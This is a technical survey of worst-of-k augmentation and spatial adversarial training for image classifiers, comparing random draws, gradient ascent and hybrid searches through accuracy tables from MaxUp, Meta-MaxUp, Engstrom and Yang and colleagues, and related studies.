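In MaxUp, Gong and colleagues use worst-of-k selection to raise accuracy on unaltered images. They argue that the worst of a few random draws is only mildly adversarial, whereas gradient ascent finds stronger adversarial examples and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, they combined the selection with Cutout, which masks a patch of the image, and varied k.

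| k | ResNet-110 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.64% | 81.59% |
| 4 | 75.26% | 81.82% |
| 10 | 75.19% | 82.48% |
| 20 | 74.37% | 82.43% |

The figures are averages over five runs, with reported spreads of 0.13 to 0.27 points. ResNet-110 gained 1.6 points with four draws but only about half as much with 20. The larger WideResNet needed ten draws for a clear gain, and 20 worked equally well. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend a larger k for larger networks, although two networks on one dataset are weak evidence for a general rule.

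The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10 (0.3 to 0.6 points) and ImageNet. With k = 4 and CutMix, ResNet-50 rose from 78.6% to 78.9% on ImageNet, and six other networks gained between 0.2 and 0.5 points. The 78.6% figure appears to come from the earlier CutMix paper, while the MaxUp network was fine-tuned for 20 additional epochs, so longer training may explain part of the 0.3-point gain. The comparison for EfficientNet-B7 seems fairer. CutMix raised its accuracy from 85.0% to 85.22%, and choosing the worst of four CutMix versions raised it to 85.45%.

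The method also worked for text. Gong and colleagues blanked out random words in the input and trained on the worse of two versions. On two standard text collections, this reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, from 55.0 to 54.3 on one and from 61.3 to 60.2 on the other.

*Data Augmentation for Meta-Learning* extends the selection to networks that learn new classes from a few examples. Each training task contains support images, from which the network adapts, and query images, which test the adapted network. The method, Meta-MaxUp, alters a whole task in m random ways, adapts the network to each altered version, and updates the network on the version with the highest query loss. The table gives the paper's reported accuracy on tasks with one example per class, drawn from a version of CIFAR-100.

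| m | CutMix only | Large pool of combined augmentations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.97% | 75.44% |
| 2 | 74.93% | 76.59% |
| 4 | 75.08% | 76.99% |

Choosing the worst of k candidates raised accuracy by 1.6 points with the large pool but lowered it by about a point when every candidate was a CutMix version. Selection may help only when the candidates differ in kind. The usual flips, crops and colour changes gave 71.95% accuracy, so most of the total gain came from better augmentation rather than from selection. Across several learning methods and two datasets, Meta-MaxUp beat a fixed pair of strong augmentations in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 0.6 points over all 20.

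### How a larger k or a wider range can hurt

Transformations that change the correct label are the clearest danger. A handwritten 6, for example, becomes a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. A good network might then assign the original label, "6", a probability of only 0.01. That gives a loss of 4.6, so the search will almost always select this version if it is among the draws. A better network doesn't help, because its loss on the mislabelled versions is even higher.

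*Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss* measured this kind of harm on text. The method replaced words in a sentence with a language model's guesses and gave more weight to the versions with higher loss. A replacement can make the original label wrong, as when "She is my daughter" becomes "He is my daughter" in a test of whether sentences are acceptable. Training with the original labels gave an average score of 78.1 over a set of language tasks, compared with 83.5 without augmentation. Using labels from a separately trained model raised the average to 84.5. The study had no comparison with original labels and equal weights, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from favouring hard versions.

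Yang and colleagues suggest setting the range by testing at which angles people still label images about as quickly as unaltered ones. The right range depends on the dataset. Meta-MaxUp improved accuracy on most of the ten datasets in one benchmark, but lowered it from 97.5% to 96.7% on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. The fixed pair of augmentations lowered it further, to 96.1%, so the drop probably came from the strength of the changes rather than the selection.

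Extreme settings can also crowd out ordinary ones in training, even when they don't change any label. Suppose the loss always rises with the size of the rotation, up to 30 degrees. The selected version is within 10 degrees of upright only if all k draws are. The probability of that is (1/3)<sup>k</sup>, or 33% for one draw, 1.2% for four and 0.002% for ten, so with many draws the network would hardly ever train on a nearly upright image. This may be why choosing the worst of five augmentation strengths lowered natural accuracy in the AugMax experiments. Mixing in the original image prevents this crowding out.

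Training with a wide range of transformations can also lower accuracy on unaltered images, even with a single random draw. On black-canvas ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues raised the rotation limit from 30 to 40 degrees and the translation limit from 24 to 32 pixels, and natural accuracy after random augmentation fell from 64.6% to 49.2%. This is a single result, so a failed training run could also explain it.

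The network's capacity may matter too. A small network might have to give up some accuracy on easy images to fit the hardest ones, which would explain why 20 draws hurt ResNet-110 but not the WideResNet. However, in *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss*, the even smaller ResNet-20's accuracy rose from 93.2% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at about 70% on CIFAR-100 when the number of versions of each image rose from ten to 20. That method trains on all the versions, and its random crops and flips are milder than Cutout, so training only on the hardest version may be as much of a problem as small capacity.

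### Worst or average at equal compute

MaxUp's CIFAR experiments compare k draws with one draw over the same 200 epochs, so the runs with more draws used more computation. A fairer baseline would use the same computation to average the loss over several versions of each image. A worst-of-10 step takes about as much computation as 13 forward passes, and a step that averages over four versions takes about as much as 12. None of the studies discussed here makes this comparison for natural accuracy.

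The closest test, in *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss*, compared weighting ten versions of each image equally with giving more weight to versions with higher losses. It ran backward passes for all ten. The table shows CIFAR-100 accuracy.

| Network | One draw | One draw, ten times the epochs | Ten versions, equal weights | Ten versions, more weight on hard ones |
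|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 68.95% | 69.45% | 68.89% | 70.01% |
| ResNet-32 | 70.66% | 71.98% | 71.59% | 72.51% |
| ResNet-44 | 71.43% | 72.83% | 72.30% | 73.18% |
| ResNet-56 | 72.22% | 73.09% | 73.44% | 74.20% |

Giving hard versions more weight raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.2 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 compared with equal weights, with the same training time. This is good evidence for favouring hard versions, but not for discarding the rest. Longer training with one draw also raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.5 to 1.4 points, so extra computation alone might have produced part of MaxUp's improvement.

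Averaging over several versions of each image can be a strong alternative to worst-of-k. In *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021) kept the batch size fixed and filled each batch with several versions of fewer images. On CIFAR-100 with batches of 1,024, accuracy was 73.7% with four versions per image and 72.1% with one, without extra computation. The advantage was smaller with small batches. They conclude that the randomness of augmentation harms training and that averaging reduces this randomness. Worst-of-k lacks this benefit because it trains on only one version of each image.

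In another comparison, a learned search for hard augmentations did no better than random choice. Adversarial AutoAugment uses reinforcement learning to choose difficult augmentations and trains on several versions of each image. *TrivialAugment* (2021) used the same multi-version setting but applied one uniformly chosen augmentation to each version, and it matched Adversarial AutoAugment's accuracy on a WideResNet-28-10. The learned policy does not pick the worst version of each image, so worst-of-k could still do better.

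*On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* (2020) proposes drawing C versions of each image and training on the S with the highest losses. This is worst-of-k when S = 1, averaging when S = C, and a compromise in between. The paper's analysis of a linear model suggests that selecting by loss is most useful when some transformations help much more than others, because random sampling gives only their average effect.

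Evidence on large models is sparse and mostly old. The largest network in the 2020 MaxUp experiments, an EfficientNet-B8 with 87 million parameters, gained 0.2 points on ImageNet. Fort and colleagues reached 86.8% on ImageNet with the large network NFNet-F5, averaging over 16 versions per image. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) uses the selection rule from *Beyond Random Augmentations* in self-supervised learning. This training uses no labels, so a gain there would not show that worst-of-k improves the accuracy of a large classifier trained on labelled images.

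## When to search differently

Gradient ascent on the angle and shifts is a weak attack, but it can work well for training. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Engstrom and colleagues found that 200 gradient steps per image left accuracy at 62.69%, while the worst of ten random draws lowered it to 20.13% and grid search lowered it to 2.80%. In some of Yang and colleagues' experiments, training with only five gradient steps (spatial PGD) gave a more robust network than training on the worst of ten draws.

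The two training methods need about the same amount of arithmetic. Each gradient step runs the network forward, then backward to the angle and shifts. The backward pass computes gradients for each layer's inputs but not for its weights, so a step takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes. Five steps take about ten forward passes, the same as ten random draws. The 200-step attack takes about 400, forty times as many as the ten draws that beat it.

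### Gradient ascent as an attack

The gradient attack starts from a random setting, so one random draw is the natural baseline. The table shows accuracy under each attack in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments.

| Network | One random draw | 200 gradient steps | Ten random draws | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
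| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.92% | 85.92% | 79.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against pixel changes | 58.33% | 33.24% | 19.38% | 6.02% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the attack caused about as many errors after 200 steps as a random setting does on its own, because the loss surface has many low peaks and flat stretches.

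On CIFAR-10, gradient steps lowered accuracy much more when the network had been trained against pixel changes. Such training tends to make the loss change more smoothly with the image, which may make the gradient's direction more useful. But on MNIST the steps lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 14 points and the pixel-trained network's by only 7, so this explanation doesn't fit every case.

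### Spatial PGD as a training method

Yang and colleagues start spatial PGD at one random setting per image, take five steps, and train on the result. Each cell in the table gives grid accuracy for worst-of-10 first and spatial PGD second.

| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 90.35% / 87.29% | 71.17% / 69.74% | 38.21% / 37.87% |
| No penalty, original image mixed in | 88.83% / 84.81% | 68.14% / 64.26% | 35.93% / 33.40% |
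| ALP penalty, original image mixed in | 92.17% / 92.42% | 75.89% / 77.72% | 49.30% / 52.58% |
| KL penalty, classification loss on original | 92.27% / 92.62% | 77.34% / 78.89% | – |

Spatial PGD does better than random draws in every comparison with a penalty, though only slightly on SVHN, and worse in every comparison without one. The second and third rows differ only in the penalty, so mixing in the original image cannot explain the reversal.

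Without a penalty, worst-of-10 leads by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, or by 0.6 with the lower figure from the paper's comparison of grids. On SVHN, it is well ahead with either figure.

When training includes ALP, doubling the number of draws to 20 still leaves worst-of-k behind spatial PGD by 1.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 points on CIFAR-100. On SVHN the two were level. Yang and colleagues report similar training times for spatial PGD and worst-of-20, though spatial PGD needs only about 60% as much arithmetic. Its gradient steps have to run one after another, which could explain why it isn't faster.

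Yang and colleagues slightly revised several CIFAR-10 numbers for the conference version. With ALP and only the altered image in the classification loss, spatial PGD still led, 77.68% to 75.67%.

A network trained with gradient steps needs a test that doesn't rely on gradients. When Yang and colleagues attacked the unpenalized CIFAR-10 network, it kept 89.87% accuracy under spatial PGD but only 69.74% on the grid. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) adds a gradient-free random search, Square Attack, to the tests of its own training method, because a network can resist gradient attacks by having uninformative gradients.

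### Why a weak attack can train well

Engstrom and colleagues expected a more reliable search to improve training further. They also judged that an earlier gradient-based method by Kanbak and colleagues made networks less robust than worst-of-10 did, and attributed this to the loss surface. The results with penalties don't fit their expectation, because training with a search that finds few errors in a finished network produced the more robust network.

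A weak search can work in training partly because training repeats the search on every pass, each time from a new random start, while an attack has only one chance per image. This doesn't explain why a weak search can beat a stronger one.

Another possible reason is that spatial PGD finds more varied settings, since it climbs to whichever peak in the loss is near its random start, while worst-of-10 favours the hardest settings. A penalty might benefit from this variety because it compares outputs at any setting, not just at the worst. But variety can't be the whole explanation, so the gradient steps must also contribute something. One random draw per image has the most variety, yet with ALP and mixed batches it reached only 71.97% on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.72% for spatial PGD.

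They may do so by flattening the loss. The step sizes were 0.03 for each shift and 0.3 for the angle. If these are pixels and degrees, and every step has this fixed length, five steps move the image by at most 0.15 pixels in each direction and 1.5 degrees. The network would then train very close to a random draw δ, at a loss of roughly

$$L(\delta) + 0.15\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_u}\right| + 0.15\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_v}\right| + 1.5\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\right| .$$

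Minimizing this lowers the slope of the loss across Δ, not just around the unaltered image. Suppose the loss on the dog rises from 0.1 at 18 degrees to 4 at 21. The slope is 1.3 per degree, so moving 1.5 degrees uphill adds about 2 to the loss. A random draw on the side of the peak would then produce a much larger correction than under random augmentation.

Still, the rise in grid accuracy from 58.29% with random augmentation to 69.74% is surprisingly large for such short moves. A difference in interpolation may also have contributed. Yang and colleagues mention TensorFlow's own interpolation and a separate differentiable version for gradient methods, and small differences between the two could affect what the network learns. They don't report results for other step sizes or for random draws made with the differentiable version, so neither explanation has been tested.

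The attack results give little support to the idea that a penalty also smooths the loss and so makes the gradient a better guide. For CIFAR-10 networks trained on mixed batches with spatial PGD, the five-step attack accounted for 12% of the drop from natural to grid accuracy without a penalty and 13% with ALP. If ALP had made gradients much more informative, the attack should have accounted for a clearly larger share.

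### Learned changes of lighting and weather

Robey and colleagues compared random draws with gradient ascent on the parameters of their learned generators. The table gives average accuracy on images with the change, and these tests did not search for the worst setting. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images.

| Change | Ordinary training | Random draws | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
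| SVHN, brightness | 30.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| SVHN, contrast | 55.9% | 74.3% | 55.2% |
| GTSRB, brightness | 40.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| GTSRB, contrast | 44.5% | 68.4% | 55.1% |
| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2% | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

The type of image change does not predict which search method does better. With brightness changes, random draws led by 19 points on SVHN but trailed by 14 on GTSRB. In nine further experiments, the researchers reused a generator on a dataset it had not been trained on. Random draws led in five of them, tied in two and trailed in two, with an average lead of 1.5 points.

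The largest gaps between gradient search and random draws may depend on training details. In the paper's experiment on k, gradient search with ten steps scored 75.7% on the SVHN brightness shift, 7 points below random draws instead of 19. Gradient search did best with a single step, at 81.9%, and more steps gave between 75.6% and 79.9%. At equal k, it also takes more compute than random draws because each step backpropagates through both the classifier and the generator.

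Robey and colleagues suggest that random draws expose the network to more varied conditions, while gradient search suits a single difficult kind of change. Gradient search may give less variety because their pseudocode starts every search at δ = 0 instead of at a random setting, but they did not test a random start.

These results are weak evidence for choosing the worst draw. If the random search chose one round per batch, as in the pseudocode, it was much weaker than the gradient search, which adjusted δ separately for each image. Training on all the random draws without selection did almost as well, so the variety of images probably explains most of the wins for random draws.

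### Conditions that favour each search

The table lists the conditions that favour each search. Only the row on penalties is based on a direct comparison for rotations and shifts. The other rows are inferred mostly from how the searches work.

| Condition | Random draws | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Few, or only one or two that matter | Many that must take particular values together |
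| Differentiability | Choices from a list, JPEG compression, outside software | Rotations, shifts, colour formulas, learned generators |
| Shape of the loss | Many peaks and flat stretches | Broad slopes that lead to high peaks |
| Failing region | A tenth of Δ or more, or many scattered pieces | A small peak with a wide slope around it |
| Hardware | Room to process many images at once | One batch already fills the processor |
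| Consistency penalty | None | KL or ALP |

The number of parameters matters because a gradient step takes about as much compute as two forward passes whether δ has three entries or 3,072, while random sampling needs many more draws when a failure depends on several parameters at once. With a single parameter, neither method is much better than trying ten evenly spaced values.

Gradient ascent is still possible when a transformation has no usable gradient. The program can estimate the slope by changing one parameter at a time and measuring the loss. This takes one forward pass for the starting point and one for each parameter, or four passes in total for rotations and shifts. Each step then takes twice as much computation as with an exact gradient, and ten passes allow only two steps.

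How well a method uses parallel hardware can matter more than how many operations it needs. With 64 images per batch, random sampling can process all ten draws for each image together, as one batch of 640. Spatial PGD has to process the 64 images five times in sequence, which uses a large processor less fully.

A very small failing region surrounded by flat loss defeats both methods.

For rotations and shifts, it seems sensible to start with worst-of-10 if training has no penalty, and to try spatial PGD if it has one. The comparisons date from 2019 and used ResNets, so for a vision transformer it is worth training with both for the same number of hours and comparing the results on the grid.

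### Hybrids that keep random draws

Spreading the draws more evenly over Δ adds no forward passes. The program divides the range of angles into ten equal slices, draws one angle from each, and draws the shifts at random as before. If a fraction p<sub>i</sub> of the settings in slice i causes errors, the chance of missing all of them is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i)\;\le\;(1-q)^{10},$$

where q is the average of the p<sub>i</sub>, or the failing share of Δ as a whole. The right-hand side is the chance that ten independent draws miss. The inequality holds because a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. Even spreading can therefore never lower the chance of finding an error on a given image.

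Evenly spread draws help most when the region where the network fails is wide. Suppose a network fails on one unbroken band of angles, whatever the shift. If the band covers 10% of the range, ten independent draws hit it 65% of the time and ten evenly spread draws about 83%. If it covers 1%, the figures are 9.6% and 10%. None of the experiments on rotations and shifts described so far used evenly spread draws in training, but the change takes so little extra work that there is little reason not to use it.

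A second option is to take gradient steps from the highest-loss draw. Six draws and two steps use the same compute as ten draws. If losses over Δ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest loss is on average 1.27σ above the mean for six draws and 1.54σ for ten, so the two steps have to add at least 0.27σ to match ten draws. Whether they can depends partly on step size. If the hardest draw on the dog is at 21 degrees and the peak is at 23, two steps of 1 degree can reach it, while two steps of 0.3 degrees cover less than a third of the distance.

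The program should also keep the highest-loss setting it visits, because a step can overshoot the peak. Spatial PGD's results with penalties suggest this hybrid is worth testing, but they don't show it would beat ten draws.

A third hybrid reuses each image's worst δ from the previous pass through the data as one of the ten candidates, alongside nine new draws. Storing three numbers for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images takes less than a megabyte. If training includes random left-right flips, the program has to reverse the signs of the stored angle and horizontal shift whenever an image's flip differs from the previous pass.

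Reuse should help most with rare failures. If a region fills 1% of Δ, at least one of nine new draws lands in it on 8.6% of passes, so the first hit takes about 12 passes on average. From then on, the program can return to that setting on every pass until another one has a higher loss, whereas without reuse it would hit the region on only about one pass in ten. But a stored setting that destroys the label will also keep coming back.

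Barbany Mayor tested an evolution strategy on MNIST that stores the worst setting found so far for each training image and samples new settings from a normal distribution around it. If a new setting is harder, it replaces the stored one and the distribution widens by 50%. Otherwise, the distribution narrows by about 10%. For rotations and shifts, grid accuracy was 86.24% with 10 attempts per step, 87.05% with 20 and 90.08% with 50, compared with 87.16% for worst-of-10.

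Memory therefore gave no advantage when the amount of computation was equal. The gain at 50 attempts might come from the extra computation alone, since the paper has no worst-of-50 network for comparison. Training lasted only about 21 passes, which left little time for stored settings to improve. The evolution strategy was a weaker attack than random draws. After ten attempts, it left an ordinary network at 37.61% accuracy, compared with 27.19% for worst-of-10. Like spatial PGD, it trained a network better than its strength as an attack would suggest.

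With shear and two scale factors added, δ had six parameters, and random draws did better than the evolution strategy. Under a worst-of-10 attack, the network trained on ten random draws had 75.91% accuracy. Two of the three networks trained with the evolution strategy had 71.41%, and the reported average implies that the third had about 19%. The two better networks had identical accuracies on every test, so the runs may not have been fully independent.

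Barbany Mayor also tried CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which parameters raise the loss together. Training with two versions ended at 9.80% accuracy, which is what a network gets by answering "0" for every MNIST test image. The cause may be the printed formula, which divides a 6 × 6 matrix by its determinant D to make the determinant 1 but actually makes it D<sup>−5</sup>. Versions without this step also failed, but with only two updates per search, so the experiment is weak evidence about CMA-ES with a larger budget.

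### Searches with more overhead

Evolutionary search is most likely to justify its extra computation when harmful settings are rare and the result of one search can be used on many images. Volpi and Murino used it to find sequences of five colour changes that defeat a face detector. About 6,000 evaluations lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 17.4%, while 15,000 random sequences lowered it only to 51.6%. *BadWorld* (2026) uses CMA-ES to search over camera paths, where the positions must form a coherent movement from frame to frame. Bayesian search fits a statistical model to the losses measured so far and uses it to choose the next setting. This makes sense when each measurement takes seconds or minutes, as in a detailed simulation, but not when it takes one pass through a small network. A learned attacker, a network that predicts a hard δ directly, suits large models. In *Segment Anything with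 Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026), each training iteration runs the main network only twice, once on the original image and once on the altered one, but the transformation must be differentiable and the attacker needs training too.
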